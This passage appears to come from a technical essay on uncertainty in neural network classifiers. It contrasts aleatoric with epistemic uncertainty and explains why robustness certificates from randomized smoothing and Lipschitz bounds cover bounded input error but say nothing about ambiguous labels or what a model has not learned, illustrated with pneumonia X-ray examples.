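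A feature that affects only the variance is easy to miss. It does not help to predict the outcome, so a model trained with the usual loss functions would not use it even if the dataset included it. One example is the annotator's identity, when some annotators are more careful than others. With yes-or-no labels, a single probability determines both the average and the variance, so an omitted feature that distorts one generally distorts the other.

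### Too simple a model and too few examples

For squared error, a classical formula separates these two sources from the aleatoric part:

expected squared error = Var(Y|x) + variance of the prediction across training sets + bias²

Gruber and colleagues match the variance of the prediction with uncertainty from limited data, and the bias with uncertainty from an unsuitable class of models. Suppose the true share of patients with features x who have pneumonia is 0.7, so Var(Y|x) is 0.21. A model that estimates this share from 20 such patients has no bias, but its estimates vary between samples with a variance of 0.21/20, or about 0.01. A model that can only predict 0.5 has no variance, but its squared bias is 0.04. With 400 patients, the first model's variance falls to about 0.0005, while the second model's squared bias stays at 0.04.

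Both errors are epistemic relative to p*(y|x). Uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part only under certain measures. Gruber and colleagues point out that the width of a prediction interval in linear regression is not such a sum.

Allowing a richer class of models can increase the uncertainty due to scarce data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which the positive cases are known to fill a rectangle. The training points are enough to classify two of three new points with certainty if the rectangle's sides must be parallel to the axes, but none of the three if the rectangle may be tilted.

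Gruber and colleagues reject the view, held by Hüllermeier and Waegeman among others, that model uncertainty can be neglected for learners as flexible as neural networks, because it assumes complete and error-free features. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A flexible enough network with unlimited data can learn p*(y|x) for the features it receives. If aleatoric uncertainty is defined as what remains given those features, it includes any uncertainty that a missing feature would have removed. The objection is stronger when the training data do not accurately reflect p*(y|x) itself.

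### Wrong labels and data from the wrong place

Wrong labels have this effect. Gruber and colleagues show that a model trained on them learns

true share + share of false positives − share of false negatives,

where all the shares refer to cases with the same input x. Suppose that annotators mislabel 10% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones, and that p*(pneumonia|x) is 0.98. False positives then make up 0.2% of the cases and false negatives 9.8%, so the model learns 0.884. Although the annotators are equally error-prone in both directions, the errors do not cancel, because there are far more sick patients to mislabel. More images labelled in the same way would only make the model surer of the wrong number. If the label to predict is the true diagnosis, this error is epistemic.

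Incomplete records can be just as misleading. Many software packages discard incomplete cases by default, which multiplies the learned probability of each label by

P(record complete | y, x) / P(record complete | x).

Suppose that half of the patients with a given image have pneumonia, and that the hospital completes the records of 90% of those patients but only 30% of the healthy ones. Overall, 60% of the records are complete. Pneumonia is therefore overrepresented among the complete records by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a model trained on those records learns a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

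The data can also come from a different population. Suppose each blood test result implies the same probability of pneumonia at a second hospital, but 60% of the patients with the image would test positive there instead of 20%. The share with pneumonia is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. A network that correctly learned 0.14 at the first hospital is wrong at the second, although the images are identical. A missing feature can therefore cause aleatoric uncertainty where the model was trained and epistemic uncertainty elsewhere.

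Labelling habits also differ between institutes. Gruber and colleagues cite a study in which experts assigned occupation codes to people's descriptions of their jobs. Experts from different institutes agreed on 57% of cases, while two experts from the same institute agreed on about 71% or 84%, depending on the institute. A model that learns one institute's labelling habits will not reproduce those of another institute.

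These errors are hard to detect from the training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare the problem to estimating the bias of a coin. Many tosses give a reliable estimate, unless somebody might swap the coin before the next toss.

### Young's two-region construction

Young's proof that epistemic uncertainty cannot be both mutual information and the part that more data would remove rests on a deliberately simple problem:

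1. An input X is either 0 or 1, and an unknown fact J is either 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Every training example has X = 0. The labels there are fair coin flips, whatever J is.
3. At X = 1, the label always equals J.
4. The model must predict the label at X = 1.

Suppose all the training patients are adults, and half of the adults with a certain image have the disease. Among children with the same image, either all have it or none do. The model has to diagnose a child.

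The total uncertainty about the child's diagnosis is 1 bit. Anyone who knew J would know the diagnosis, so the aleatoric part is zero and the mutual information between the label and J is 1 bit. Data from adults are equally probable under both values of J, so data from a million more adults would leave the mutual information at 1 bit. Learning the diagnosis of a single child would reduce it to zero.

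This bit of uncertainty is epistemic if we define epistemic uncertainty as mutual information. But if we define it as the uncertainty that more training data from the same distribution removes, the bit must be aleatoric, even though one label from the right place would eliminate it.

The effect also occurs in less extreme cases. If the label at X = 1 matches J only 90% of the time, the epistemic part is 0.53 bit, as for X-ray B, where one model gave 0.9 and the other 0.1. Data from X = 0 never reduce it, but ten labels from X = 1 bring its expected value below 0.01 bit. If one training example in 10,000 comes from X = 1, ordinary data collection eventually reduces the epistemic part, but after 7,500 examples at least a quarter of the 0.53 bit is expected to remain. In a related problem with continuous inputs, data from the familiar region raised the epistemic part by about a quarter as the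 training set grew from 2 to 32 examples.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds:

- aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if J were known;
- sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which unlimited data from the training distribution would remove;
- mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which only data collected in some other way would remove.

To measure the epistemic kinds, one specifies the allowed ways of collecting data and finds the lowest mutual information they can reach. For the child, this minimum is 1 bit if data can come only from adults and 0 bits if it can also come from children. The sample-reducible part is the current mutual information minus the adults-only minimum, or 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The mechanism-reducible part is the adults-only minimum minus the minimum with children included, or 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

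A missing feature is a different problem from mechanism-reducible uncertainty. The hospital can reduce mechanism-reducible uncertainty by learning about J from other patients, then diagnose the child from the same image as before. But to use a missing feature such as a blood test result, it has to test the child, which changes x. Young's division does not cover a model class that is too simple, because the construction assumes that the learner considers the correct possibilities and only has to find out which one holds.

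Young accepts that the contradiction disappears if "reducible" has always meant reducible in principle, by data of some kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman do write "in principle", and they ask what "reducible" means. But Young argues that this reading requires stating which data are allowed, which leads to the three-way division. Young adds that researchers still use the narrower meaning in practice, whatever they say they believe. Some validate an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows, and at least one widely used method builds the shrinkage into its formula.

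The objection successfully defends the definition. If epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing p*(y|x), the child's bit of uncertainty is epistemic and there is no paradox. But Young is right that a hospital cannot tell from a single number for epistemic uncertainty whether to collect more data or different data. Young's criticism of active learning, in which a program chooses the examples to have labelled, seems too broad. A program that can request a label for a child will solve the problem at once, and fails only if all available candidates are adults.

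Relative to p*(y|x), the sources of error fall into place as follows.

| Source of error | Kind | What removes it | Other classifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input ambiguous in itself | Aleatoric | Only a further feature, if one exists | – |
| Noisy measurement, with the same noise in training | Aleatoric | A better instrument | Epistemic if the modeller can get better readings, by the rule of Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen |
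| Noisy measurement, without noise in training | Epistemic | Training on equally noisy readings | – |
| Feature never recorded | Aleatoric | Recording the feature | Epistemic (Kumar and colleagues); epistemic if the modeller can still measure it (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen) |
| Model class too simple | Epistemic | A richer class | Aleatoric, if defined by the best model in the class |
| Too few training examples | Epistemic | More of the same data | Sample-reducible (Young) |
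| Wrong training labels | Epistemic | Accurate labels | Model uncertainty (Gruber and colleagues) |
| Training data from the wrong place | Epistemic | Data from the right place | Mechanism-reducible (Young); aleatoric, if "epistemic" means removable by more of the same data |

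## What a certificate covers: bounded error in the input

Ambiguous inputs and noisy measurements both cause aleatoric uncertainty. A robustness certificate covers bounded error in the input, not aleatoric uncertainty as a whole, though some papers could suggest otherwise. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, list both random measurement noise and adversarial attacks as forms of uncertainty that call for certification. Kumar and colleagues write that ordinary smoothing certificates neglect epistemic uncertainty, which could suggest that they cover aleatoric uncertainty.

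Worst-case error in the input, random noise in the input, and a label that stays uncertain even when the input is exact are three separate problems. A certificate fully addresses worst-case error, gives a weak guarantee against random noise, and does not address label ambiguity.

### Worst-case error

Suppose a faulty detector distorts an X-ray, so that the network receives x instead of the true image x₀. The hospital cannot recover x₀, but its engineers have established that the norm of the distortion never exceeds 0.5. If the certified radius at x is 0.95, then x₀ lies within the certified ball around x, and the network would have given it the same answer. Only the size of the distortion matters, so the guarantee holds even if the distortion is systematic, depends on the image, or was chosen by an attacker. The limit of 0.5 has to come from tests of the equipment, because the certificate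 contains no information about how large the errors are.

The guarantee is that two predictions agree, but both can be wrong. In the earlier blood value example, the disease is present exactly when the value lies between 2.5 and 7.5, and the instrument is off by up to 1. A classifier that applies this rule to the reading has a radius of 2.5 at a reading of 5, so the instrument's error cannot have changed the prediction. At a reading of 3, the radius is only 0.5, and a quarter of the patients with that reading are healthy. The radius is small where the diagnosis is uncertain, but only because the classifier's boundaries are in the right place.

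Suppose that another classifier has wrongly learned to report the disease for every value between 1 and 9. Its radius at a reading of 3 is 2, well above the instrument's error. The classifier would answer "disease" for every true value compatible with the reading, but that answer is still wrong for a quarter of the patients.

### From a radius to a noise level

Physical noise rarely has a strict limit. A common model adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of the d pixel values. The squared norm of the noise is then a sum of d squares that average s² each, so

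‖noise‖ ≈ s × √d.

In high dimensions the norm hardly varies from one draw to the next. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.4. A certified radius of 0.5 therefore matches the typical norm of noise with s of about 0.5/55.4 = 0.009, or 2.3 of 255 brightness levels. About half of all draws at this strength fall outside the ball, but lowering s to 0.0087 brings 99.9% of them inside.

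The same radius covers less noise per pixel in a larger image. For a greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 224, so even the radius of 0.95 covers noise of only about s = 0.004, or roughly one brightness level.

Random noise is usually far less harmful than this conversion suggests, because most of it points in directions that do not affect the prediction. Suppose the classifier's boundary is flat and 0.5 away from the small colour image. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the predicted class, and its standard deviation is s, whatever the number of pixels. With s = 0.25, the noise has a norm of about 14 but crosses the boundary in only 2.3% of draws. The certificate does not reflect this, because it covers only inputs inside the ball.

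Randomized smoothing shows the same gap within a single procedure. If at least 95% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.25 receive the winning label, the base classifier already has a guarantee against random noise at that level. The resulting certified radius is 0.41, which on a 3,072-dimensional image covers random noise only up to s = 0.007. The procedure exchanges a 95% guarantee against strong random noise for a guarantee against every change within that radius, which is useful against an attacker but more conservative than necessary for a noisy sensor.

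### Certifying against random noise directly

Anderson and Sojoudi's method requires a clean input, its correct class, and a noise distribution that can be sampled. It does not consider the worst case.

1. Choose a tolerable risk ε that noise changes the answer, and a tolerable chance δ that the certificate is false.
2. Draw N noisy copies of the input, with N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + 1).
3. For each copy, compute the margin, which is the network's output for the correct class minus its output for a rival class.
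4. If the smallest margin is not negative, certify that the rival overtakes the correct class with probability at most ε.

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, the formula requires 25,026 copies. The reasoning resembles that for a unanimous vote in smoothing. If noise made the rival win more than once in 1,000 draws, the probability of 11,500 copies in a row without a failure would be at most about 1 in 100,000. The formula requires about twice as many copies because it comes from a more general theorem. The number does not depend on the size of the network or the image, or on the shape of the noise.

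The tests used networks that classify handwritten digits, with uniform noise and a randomly chosen rival class. The radii here limit how much any single pixel can change (the ℓ∞ norm), and each is an average over ten images.

| Network | Worst-case certificate | Random noise, 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 20 neurons | 0.027 | 0.35 |
| 3 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.024 | 0.65 |
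| 4 hidden layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.010 | 0.57 |

Part of the gap comes from loose worst-case bounds. *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, a longer paper by Anderson and Sojoudi, reports that the exact worst-case radius of the smallest network is about 0.07. Tolerating a 0.1% risk therefore multiplies that network's radius by about 5, not by the 13 that the table suggests. Random noise can still do harm, and the paper cites experiments in which small uniform noise caused error rates well over 10%, and in which noise that switches between two values sometimes caused errors on every image.

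These certificates can fail completely against an attacker, who will look for the rare inputs that the method tolerates. Anderson and Sojoudi regard the two settings as separate problems that need separate methods. The noise during use must also match the noise in the samples, although they note that the method extends to a finite list of possible distributions.

The method starts from a clean input and adds noise, but a hospital has a noisy input and wants to know about the clean one. This doesn't matter for a worst-case certificate, because if x₀ is within R of x, then x is within R of x₀. For random noise, it matters how common the possible true inputs are. Suppose the blood reading is again 3, the classifier applies the correct rule, and values below 2.5 are three times as common as values above it. When noise is added to the reading, the classifier outputs "disease" for 75% of the copies,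 but only half of the patients with this reading have a true value above 2.5.

Blohm and colleagues use probability differently. They draw a sample of inputs, run a worst-case check on each, and bound the share of confident predictions on future inputs that would fail the check. They treat which patients arrive as random, but still allow each patient's image to contain any error up to the stated size.

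### Ambiguous labels

An image can be free of noise and still be ambiguous. Suppose that half of the patients with a certain X-ray have pneumonia, and the same is true of every image within a distance of 10. A network that answers "pneumonia" for all these images has a true radius of at least 10 and is wrong about half of the patients. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point to the extreme case of a classifier that gives the same answer for every input and so has an infinite radius, even where p*(y|x) is split evenly. Conversely, an image that any physician would classify without hesitation can have a small radius if the network's decision boundary is badly placed.

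Kumar and colleagues found very little relationship between certified radii and confidence scores in the smoothed networks of Cohen and colleagues. Many ImageNet photographs had low scores and the largest radius the procedure can give, while some CIFAR-10 images had high scores and small radii. A low score doesn't prove that a photograph is ambiguous, but in the examples they show, the images with large radii also look about as clear as those with small radii.

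A theorem by Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, seems to contradict this because it uses a stricter definition of robustness. They require the prediction to match every label that can occur in the neighbourhood. No single prediction can match two labels for the same image, so the theorem implies that a classifier can be robust only at inputs whose label is certain. They acknowledge that published evaluations check only that the prediction is constant and matches the recorded label of the original input, because nobody knows the true labels of the neighbours.

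The two definitions can give different figures for the same classifier. Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely for each of 20% of a hospital's X-rays, the rest are clear-cut, and the groups of images lie far apart. The best possible classifier is right in 90% of cases, and its certified accuracy by the usual definition can also be 90%. By the strict definition, it is robust on only 80%. The usual definition also counts half of the ambiguous X-rays, because their recorded diagnosis happens to match the prediction.

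Ambiguity thus limits certified accuracy across a test set, but not the radius at a single input. Requiring a radius lowers the limit further. Zhang and Sun show that training for robustness amounts to fitting a blurred version of the data, in which each input takes on some of its neighbours' labels. If blood values are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a patient with a true value of 2.6 is certainly ill, but only 60% of the values within 0.5 of it belong to ill patients. Even the exact rule can certify only 80% of patients at radius 0.5, since the others lie within 0.5 of 2.5 or 7.5. This loss is not aleatoric uncertainty, because the blood value determines the diagnosis.

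The loss is smaller if a certificate allows a few changed answers. A companion paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), proves that the ceiling rises with the share of the neighbourhood in which the answer may differ. In the blood example, letting the answer differ in 10% of the neighbourhood raises the ceiling from 80% to 84%. The paper also notes that human annotators gave uncertain labels to over a third of the CIFAR-10 images they were shown, so ambiguity is common even in a standard benchmark.

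Zhang and Sun estimate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%; the best method had reached 62.84% by 2023. Their limit is for changes bounded in each pixel, so the higher accuracies certified for small ℓ2 radii do not contradict it. But the estimate requires the probability density of images in 3,072 dimensions, which is very hard to infer from a data set of this size, and newer results suggest that the limit is too low.

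### When the ball contains another class

The true label can also change within the ball. Jacobsen and colleagues describe inputs that an attacker has altered to change their true class without changing the classifier's answer. They call the underlying fault excessive invariance. One of their examples is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. Most small changes leave each pixel on the same side of the threshold, so the classifier is very robust. But an image that people read as a 1 and another that they read as a 4 can become identical after this step.

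The same five researchers tested a certified classifier in a second paper, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). The classifier's developers had proved that it classifies at least 87% of handwritten digits correctly when every pixel may change by up to 0.4. This limit is large, since changes of 0.5 can turn any digit into a uniform grey square.

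Tramèr and colleagues used a program to alter 100 digits. For each one, it searched for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards that image as far as the limit permitted. One of the researchers altered another 50 by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

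| Altered digits | Alteration successful | Classifier's answer matched people's |
|---|---|---|
| 100 automatic | 37% | 63% |
| 50 by hand | 88% | 12% |

On the automatic set, the classifier's answer matched the original label 96% of the time, about as the proof implies. The proof is correct, as Tramèr and colleagues say, but under its definition of error, "3" is the right answer for an image that people read as a 5.

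Robust training made this problem worse. On digits that people read differently after automatic alteration, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five defended networks agreed between 8% and 27% of the time. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the fault, because the data set contains only tidy, centred digits and no in-between shapes. A crude feature, such as the number of bright pixels, can then predict the label and also survive large changes. Training on shifted and rotated digits improved agreement with people, but not to the level of the undefended network.

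A better choice of radius would not remove the problem entirely. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 norm 19, while random noise of the same norm was imperceptible. A radius below 19 leaves out some harmless noise, and a radius of 19 or more includes the pineapple image. They also prove that finding a distance measure without this defect is as hard as the classification task, because anyone with such a measure could classify every image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

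The digit results may still be relevant in practice, even though the radii certified for photographs are mostly much smaller than 19. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports training a CIFAR-10 network that withstood a standard set of attacks on 73.71% of test images, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. This is above Zhang and Sun's ceiling, although attacks can miss weaknesses that a proof would have to rule out. Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong.

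They judged 727 of these images invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. In about 280 of those (39%, or 3% of the test set), most of the labellers made the same wrong choice as the network, often because the picture now clearly showed something else. The study is small and its labellers were not independent, but it suggests that a classifier with a perfect certificate at 8/255 would sometimes have to contradict what people see.

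Suppose the classifier receives an image that looks like a 5 and answers "3". The answer is right if somebody wrote a 3 and scanning errors altered it, but wrong if somebody wrote a 5. Where errors this large occur, the image could have come from either digit, just as a blood reading of 3 could come from a healthy person or a sick one. This is aleatoric uncertainty caused by noise, and a certificate with a large radius guarantees only that the classifier gives the same answer in both cases.

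### How much of the claim survives

Certificates address noisy inputs when the error has a known limit, in the sense that they can show the error did not change the answer. For random noise, the guarantee is valid but so conservative that a direct test is usually more informative. If a classifier labels an X-ray "pneumonia" with a certified radius of 0.95, a physician can rule out that a distortion smaller than 0.95 produced this answer. But the certificate would be just as valid if half of all patients with that X-ray were healthy, so the claim that certificates address ambiguous inputs should be dropped.

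## Why a certificate is silent about what the model has not learned

A certificate also does not show whether the network had enough suitable data to answer well, which is a matter of epistemic uncertainty. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A certificate depends only on the trained classifier f and the input x.
2. The epistemic uncertainty at x also depends on the training data and on p*(y|x).
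3. Two situations can share f and x but differ in the training data or in p*(y|x).

The certificate is then the same in both situations even though the epistemic uncertainty differs, so one cannot infer that uncertainty from the certificate.

The first premise holds for both families of methods. The Lipschitz formula needs the network's outputs at x and a bound on how fast they can change. Randomized smoothing needs f, x, a noise level, random draws of noise and a permitted error rate. Neither needs a training example or a diagnosis, and Cohen and colleagues note that their theorem holds regardless of how f is trained. Training affects the radius only through f, so two training histories that produce the same f give the same radius.

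The second premise follows from the definitions. The regret E*(x) compares the model's prediction with p*(y|x), and the expected regret averages over the candidates for p*(y|x) that are still plausible given the training data. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) gives two reasons why the distribution a classifier has learned can differ from that of the cases it is used on. First, there may be too little training data, or the model may be unsuitable. Second, the new cases may come from a different population. Only labelled data from the new population can reduce the second kind of difference, and there is typically no way to know how large either kind is.

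### Cases with the same certificate

The simplest case is a program that answers "pneumonia" for every image. Its certified radius is infinite, whether a hospital chose it after following thousands of patients on a ward where everybody has pneumonia or somebody wrote it without having seen a single patient.

A common measure of progress in randomized smoothing gives such programs high scores. The average certified radius is the mean of the radii over a test set, with every wrong prediction counted as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a constant classifier can make this average arbitrarily large, given enough noisy copies. In the paper's example, two classes are equally common and σ is 1. The constant classifier classifies half of the cases correctly, while a rival gives the correct class 90% of the votes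 in every case and is therefore always right. With 200 copies per case, the constant classifier averages 0.913 and the rival 0.909. With the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier would average about 1.9, and the rival could not exceed 1.28.

The same bias affects real networks. Sun and colleagues found that the leading training methods had raised the average radius while making networks worse on hard images. They then achieved the highest average radius yet on CIFAR-10, partly by discarding the hard images during training, which shows that a network can raise its average radius by learning less.

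Suppose a network learns from patients at a city hospital, where 95% of those with a certain shadow on the X-ray have pneumonia. A hospital in a mining town then installs the same network. Dust has scarred the lungs of many patients there. These scars produce the same shadow, and only 10% of patients with the shadow have pneumonia.

| | City hospital | Mining town |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "pneumonia" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
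| Certified radius | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| True share with pneumonia | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.29 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Epistemic uncertainty (regret) | 0 bits | 3.43 bits |
| Wrong answers | 5% | 90% |

Both certificates are valid. A distortion smaller than 0.58 would not change the answer in either place, but in the mining town the answer is usually wrong.

The training data can also differ while p*(y|x) stays the same. In the earlier example, the disease is present exactly when a blood value lies between 2.5 and 7.5. Two laboratories measure this value without error, and each sets its classifier's lower boundary halfway between the nearest healthy and ill patients in its data. The first laboratory has ten patients, and the nearest are a healthy one at 1.5 and an ill one at 3.5. The second has 10,000, and the nearest are at 2.499 and 2.501. Both boundaries are at 2.5, so for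 a patient with a value of 3, both classifiers answer "disease" with a radius of 0.5.

The second laboratory has good reason to trust this answer. The first laboratory's answer happens to be right, but its data show only that the true boundary lies somewhere between 1.5 and 3.5. If every position in that range is equally plausible, there is a one in four chance that the boundary lies above 3 and the patient is healthy. That is 0.81 bits of uncertainty, all of it epistemic, because anyone who knew the boundary would know the diagnosis.

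These cases show that a certificate cannot determine epistemic uncertainty, but the two may still be statistically related. The classifier is learned from the training data, so its radii may tend to be smaller where the data were sparse.

The argument also applies to the confidence score, because it too is a function of f and x. In the mining town, the score of 0.95 is as uninformative as the radius. But the score estimates a probability, so the hospital can use labelled cases to find out that it is too high and then correct it. The radius of 0.58 can't be corrected this way, because no value of p*(y|x) would make it too high or too low.

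### Secure labels and confident labels

Kumar and colleagues treat adversarial attacks and epistemic uncertainty as separate reasons why a classifier can fail. In their terms, ordinary smoothing certifies that a label is secure, meaning that no small perturbation can change it, but does not show whether a user should be confident in it. They imagine a two-class classifier that gives the same label to 95% of the noisy copies of an input, each time with a low score. Smoothing counts a vote with a score of 51% the same as one with 99%, so the label gets a large certified radius although it deserves little confidence.

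As evidence that this happens in practice, they found only a weak relationship between certified radii and confidence scores. They plotted the two against each other for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, both with σ = 0.25.

Kumar and colleagues give no correlation coefficient. Many of the ImageNet images also have a certified radius of about 0.95, the largest that 100,000 copies can certify, which hides any differences between their true radii. They add that scores on ImageNet may be lower simply because it has 1,000 classes.

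An earlier paper, *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020), found a close relationship between the radii and a function of the loss. It estimated the radii of 100 handwritten digits for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and a straight line explained 93% of the variation. A small neural network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 showed the same trend, apart from some outliers.

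For a correct prediction, the log loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence score, so this result largely links the radius to the score. In a two-class linear classifier, the link is exact because the distance to the boundary is the gap between the two logits divided by a constant. How closely the radius and score agree therefore depends on the network.

Neither result settles whether the radius tracks epistemic uncertainty, because the score itself measures it poorly and is often high even for out-of-distribution inputs. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) attributes part of the problem to how the last layer computes the score. With two classes, the score depends on a single weighted sum of the network's internal features. An X-ray from an unfamiliar machine can have very unusual features but the same weighted sum as a typical X-ray, and therefore the same score. Shin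 and Kim propose combining the score with a measure of how typical the features are of the predicted class.

The experiment of Kumar and colleagues therefore shows less than the argument does, only that two functions of f and x can disagree. Even if the functions had agreed perfectly, each would have had the same value in the city as in the mining town.

### Certified accuracy uses true labels

Certified accuracy is no exception, because researchers use the true labels only after certification, to count how many of the certified predictions were correct. The result describes a whole test set and does not identify which certified predictions are wrong.

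A physician would want to know how often a certified prediction is right, which certified accuracy does not measure. Suppose two networks each classify 1,000 test X-rays. The first certifies 700 of its predictions at radius 0.5, and 640 of those are right. The second certifies all 1,000 at the same radius, and 640 are right. Both have a certified accuracy of 64% at that radius, but a certified prediction is right 91% of the time with the first network and 64% of the time with the second. To tell the networks apart, the physician also needs to know how many wrong predictions each one certified.

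Even the 91% applies only to patients like those in the test set. If the test X-rays came from the city hospital, the figure would stay the same after the mining town installed the network, though the network would make many more errors there.

### What abstention detects

A smoothed classifier declines to answer when the vote is too close, which can look like a sign of ignorance. The margin it requires depends on the number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues describe a procedure that returns a class without a radius and takes less computation than certification, and they ran it on ImageNet with σ = 0.25. Under this procedure, if all votes go to two classes and the permitted error rate is 0.1%, the winner needs at least 67 of 100 votes, but only about 5,165 of 10,000.

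| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

The abstentions nearly vanish as the number of copies grows, although the network has learned nothing new. They occurred mostly because there were too few votes to determine a winner.

Abstentions do carry some information about errors. When the number of copies rose from 100 to 10,000, the procedure answered an additional 11% of the images and got about 64% of those wrong, compared with 26% of the images it had answered from the start. But even with 100 copies, it gave wrong answers on 23% of all images instead of abstaining.

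A split vote means the input lies near one of the classifier's boundaries, relative to the strength of the noise. When the network is wrong about an input far from any boundary, the vote is not split, so the network does not abstain. The constant classifier never abstains, and in the mining town the network abstains no more often on the shadow than it did in the city. Däubener and colleagues also had the classifier abstain when a chosen measure of uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and report that this helped to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

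### Radius as a predictor of error

A small radius may still be a useful warning. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether the radius separates correct predictions from wrong ones. They estimated each radius by attacking the image with stronger and stronger perturbations until the predicted class changed. Unlike a certified radius, which can err only by being too small, such an estimate can be too large, because an attack may miss the smallest perturbation that changes the class.

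One of their measures of success, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a larger radius than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They compared three ways of training a ResNet-18: standard training, adversarial training on images perturbed to raise the loss, and a reversed version on images perturbed to lower it. The radii are the largest change to any pixel, in units of 0.0001.

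| Training | Median radius, correct | Median radius, wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.825 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.825 |

In each network, wrong predictions have radii smaller than those of correct predictions by a factor of five or more. But adversarial training enlarged the radii of both groups without separating them any better. A radius of 4.9 is nearly three times the median for errors in the standard network, but it is the median for errors in the adversarially trained one. The size of a radius therefore means little unless we know the typical radius of the same network's errors.

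In a larger network on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the AUROC from 0.926 to 0.955. Reversed training, which shrinks the radii, raised it almost as much, to 0.950, so larger radii are very unlikely to explain the gain.

Yan and Weng then designed a training method that enlarges the radius around training images the network classifies correctly and shrinks it around those it misclassifies. In the resulting CIFAR-10 network, the radius predicted errors better than the confidence score did, with an AUROC of 0.959 against 0.937. On ImageNet the confidence score did better, with 0.868 against 0.847. Catching 95% of the ImageNet errors would also mean rejecting 53% of the correct predictions when filtering by radius, compared with 47% when filtering by confidence score.

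On CIFAR-10, the AUROC stayed between 0.957 and 0.965 across several ways of estimating the radius, including a very rough one. Certified radii might therefore predict errors about as well, except where many of them equal the maximum that smoothing allows and so cannot be ranked.

Stability under perturbation has its clearest advantage over confidence in detecting attacks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested a score that measures how consistent a model's prediction stays when the image is perturbed. Across 14 models, the task was to tell ordinary images from attacked ones in which each pixel had changed by up to 4/255. The consistency score reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.105 for the confidence score. Confidence did far worse than chance because the attack makes the network very confident in the wrong class. The attacks were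 not designed to evade the consistency score, so it might perform worse against an attacker who targeted it.

The consistency score lost its advantage on unfamiliar images. For photographs of house numbers, its AUROC was 0.841, compared with 0.889 for a measure of distance from the training data. For CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, its AUROC was 0.844, slightly below the confidence score's 0.853.

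### Radii on unfamiliar inputs

An input unlike the training data can still have a large radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier with two classes, the smoothing formula gives the exact distance to the boundary when the vote shares are exact. Suppose such a classifier uses two measurements and chooses a class by whether the first is above 0, and that all the training data lie within a distance of 5 from the origin. An input at (1, 0) has a radius of 1. An input at (1, 1000) also has a radius of 1, although it is far from all the training data. An input at (1000, 0) is about equally far from the training data, but its radius is 1000.

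Real networks tend to behave better than this. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a detector, fDBD, which relies on the observation that features of familiar inputs tend to lie farther from the boundaries than those of unfamiliar ones. The detector averages the distances to the boundaries and divides by the distance from the mean of the training data. In the linear example, this division would stop the radius of 1,000 from looking reassuring. The division requires information about the training data, which a certificate does not use.

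*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) measured how far inputs lie from the decision boundary of a small network trained on handwritten digits. The average distance was 5.86 for digits and 4.77 for pictures of clothing, with standard deviations of 0.62 and 0.82. If both sets of distances follow bell curves, a threshold that accepts 95% of the digits also accepts about 47% of the clothing. Distance to the boundary can therefore be a weak signal that an input is unfamiliar, even when the input belongs to none of the network's classes. These distances are not certified radii.

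Certified radii on altered photographs are harder to interpret. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) found that the average certified radius of leading smoothed networks fell considerably on some kinds of corrupted image. Since that average counts wrong predictions as zero, a drop in accuracy would lower it even if the radii stayed the same.

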